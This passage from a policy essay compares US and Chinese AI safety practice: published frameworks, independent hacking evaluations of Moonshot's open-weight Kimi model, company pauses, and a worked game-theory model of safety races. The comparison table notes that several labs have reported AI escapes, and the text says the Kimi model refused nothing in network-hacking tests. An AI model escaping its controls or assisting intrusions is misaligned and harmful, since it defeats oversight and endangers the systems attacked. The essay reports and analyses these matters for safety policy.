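| Dangerous-capability tests | Companies publish few | Three leaders publish detailed tests, Meta fewer, and xAI's have large gaps | Private tests in China |
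| Published safety frameworks | DeepSeek since December 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba had none in June | All five companies in the index | Whether companies will follow them under pressure |
| Independent evaluation | A safety group and a state institute test models | Outsiders test some models before release, sometimes for pay | Which Chinese models did badly in the state tests |
| Safety research | Serious, but from fewer specialists | More of it, though with no convincing plan for controlling future AI | Unpublished work in both countries |
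| Open-weight release | Common, even for very capable models | The leaders keep their best models closed | How people use the downloaded copies |
| Incident disclosure | MiniMax is a recent example | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes | Accidents that companies kept quiet, probably a bigger gap for China |
| Pauses | None known over loss of control | Two by OpenAI, a delay by Anthropic | Private pauses in China |

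Open weights are the clearest difference, and they have benefits as well as dangers. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in because more restricted American models were less useful.

The dangers became much more concrete in December. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated company networks, in which Moonshot's model did about as well at hacking as one of the models Washington had pulled in June. Moonshot had published its model's weights in November. The model refused nothing, so the testers didn't have to trick it into helping. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that a successful attack cost about $42.

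Chinese officials can't easily claim they hadn't considered this risk. In his September essay, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called Anthropic's Mythos a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Two months later, a Chinese company made a comparable model freely available to anyone, and no regulator is known to have objected.

### Reading American statements like Chinese ones

A Chinese analyst who applied the rules for party documents to Washington would first rank sources by their authority. An executive order outranks a cabinet secretary's interview, and both are better evidence of government policy than statements by House Speaker Mike Johnson, who leads one chamber of the legislature, or Dario Amodei, who runs a company. Americans should be equally careful about treating Liang Wenfeng's statements as Beijing's policy.

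The next step is to check what officials do. The June order described a voluntary system, but within weeks the Commerce Department treated it as compulsory. Someone who read only the order would have underestimated American control, just as someone who read only China's "AI+" policy could miss the support for frontier research. Washington also isn't always more open than Beijing. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

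Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development on certain conditions, mainly that strong competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. No company has promised to go first. Until such an agreement is close, they give up nothing by making the offer, so it deserves about as much weight as Beijing's declarations about human control.

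Thorbecke notes that Anthropic has also warned investors about existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because it gave up training time while its competitors carried on. The pauses were short, though, and a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation might also have paused.

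### The three tests

Both countries pass the first test, which is whether the government recognises the danger. The American government has intervened over dangerous models, and Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since 2024. The evidence is weaker for the top leaders in both countries, who talk about staying ahead or catching up at least as much as they talk about the danger.

Neither country does well on the second test, which compares precautions with the danger. The leading American companies take more visible precautions, but they are building the most dangerous systems, and the index's reviewers thought their plans were far too weak. Chinese companies have less powerful models and seem to take fewer precautions. Moonshot's release of its model weights is the strongest evidence against China, because the hacking danger was already publicly known and the company could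 have withheld them.

On the third test, stopping after a warning, the United States has the better record. This is mostly because of OpenAI, which stopped only after things had gone wrong. China has not publicly faced a similar accident with a frontier model, so there is little evidence of how it would respond.

By the strict definition, one can reasonably argue that both countries are reckless. The case against the United States may be stronger in one respect, because American companies have seen more of the danger first-hand.

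### Racing to the precipice

If a democracy and a one-party state both accept too much risk, the cause may be something they share. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which competition alone produces danger, regardless of how a country chooses its leaders.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability set by luck and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster for everyone.

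Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity" (*e*). If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* at 1, capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose perfect safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each can expect 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60 per cent and its AI works 90 per cent of the time, so it can expect about 0.54 and has a reason to cut safety.

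The other team reasons the same way, and they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. They stop there because a team that went down to 0.4 would win more often but suffer too many disasters to gain by it. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing course alone. Each team can now expect 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent.

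For *n* teams whose capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, the equilibrium is:

safety = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A wider range of capabilities (a larger *µ*) increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If capabilities in the example ranged from 0 to 2, both teams would stay perfectly safe.

The outcome also depends on what the teams know about each other. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. At that level, the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. When *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent with a lead of 0.4 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1.

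| Chance of disaster, with capabilities between 0 and 1 | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The model is useful for checking arguments about China, but its percentages aren't forecasts. A real race goes on for years, some precautions take almost no time, and an AI company can make money without coming first.

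Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that China is only part of the problem. Suppose four American teams and one Chinese team are all equally hostile to each other, and nobody knows any team's capabilities. Removing the Chinese team lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to 75 per cent, because the four American teams are still racing each other. Keeping the Chinese team but merging the American teams into one would lower it to 50 per cent. An American company may fear a Chinese success far more than a domestic one, though, and Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement.

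The model also shows why beliefs about AGI can be dangerous even if they are wrong. Scott Bessent's fear of permanent subservience to a Chinese superintelligence amounts to setting *e* close to 1. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the dilemma between the two countries is real, but he shares the nuclear specialists' doubts about that fear. If leaders on both sides came to share those doubts, *e* would fall.

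The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not about each other's precautions, so it doesn't count against inspecting precautions. An agreement needs inspectors who can check them, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

Companies behave somewhat like the teams in the model. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. DeepSeek's tiers also depend on competitors. Amodei's rule, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, is close to the model's rule for a leader whose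 rivals can all see where it stands.

But competition can't explain why Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI, since both are in the same race and the same country. Regime type is also still relevant, because a government can change the number of teams by merging laboratories, which Beijing could probably do more easily than Washington, and its leaders' fears help determine *e*.

### Ahead and behind

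A country that is behind in the race can look careful simply because its models can't yet do much damage. In July 2026, British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A model at that level is less likely to break into another company's systems, even if its developer has done little to prevent it.

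Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, made a similar point. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating, and said its developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". The suggestion to speed up is alarming, but a gap in capability is a plausible explanation of why Chinese laboratories have had less to report.

Laboratories that are behind can also look careless because they copy the leaders' work. Many Chinese laboratories first built their language models on Meta's open ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. If they also rely on American alignment and security work, as Martin Chorzempa thinks, their lack of published safety research may be a way to save money rather than a sign of indifference.

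The plan is flawed, though, because American companies rely heavily on restricting who can use a model and blocking dangerous requests, and a company that publishes its weights gives up both. Even if Moonshot copies a training method from Anthropic, it can't monitor what people do with Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers.

Companies that are behind often publish their weights as a strategy for catching up. Meta and Mistral, both based in democracies, did it partly to win users from companies with better models. The index fits this explanation fairly well, since the three companies that led in capability also got the three highest safety scores, and Mistral, far behind them, came last. But nine companies are too few to settle the question, and leaders also have more money for safety teams and more journalists watching them.

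### If China draws level

The explanations predict different things about a China that is no longer behind.

| Explanation | What should happen if China draws level |
|---|---|
| The party avoids AI it can't control | Regulators hold back strong Chinese models over loss of control, even if this gives up ground to America |
| One-party rule hides errors | Chinese accidents become more common, and foreigners or leaks reveal most of them |
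| Competition drives risk | Laboratories in both countries cut tests and drop promises as the gap closes |
| Position drives behaviour | Chinese laboratories test more, disclose more and keep their best weights, because they can no longer leave the hard problems to Americans |

The gap is already small in some areas. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

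The early evidence is mixed. American companies weakened their pledges as the gap narrowed, which fits the competition explanation, but OpenAI later paused and Anthropic delayed its next model, which fits it less well. A company about six months ahead can delay for two months and still lead, so a pause by a company with a rival only weeks behind would be more revealing.

In China, the position explanation predicts DeepSeek's new policy and MiniMax's disclosure, but not Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax's caution may also have another cause. It will offer the withheld abilities only to approved research institutions inside China, and it announced this two months after Beijing proposed export controls on the most capable models. A company afraid of its own model might do that, but so would one whose government wanted to keep a valuable technology at home. These two motives would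 be easier to tell apart if MiniMax refused to give those abilities to a Chinese customer that Beijing wanted to have them.
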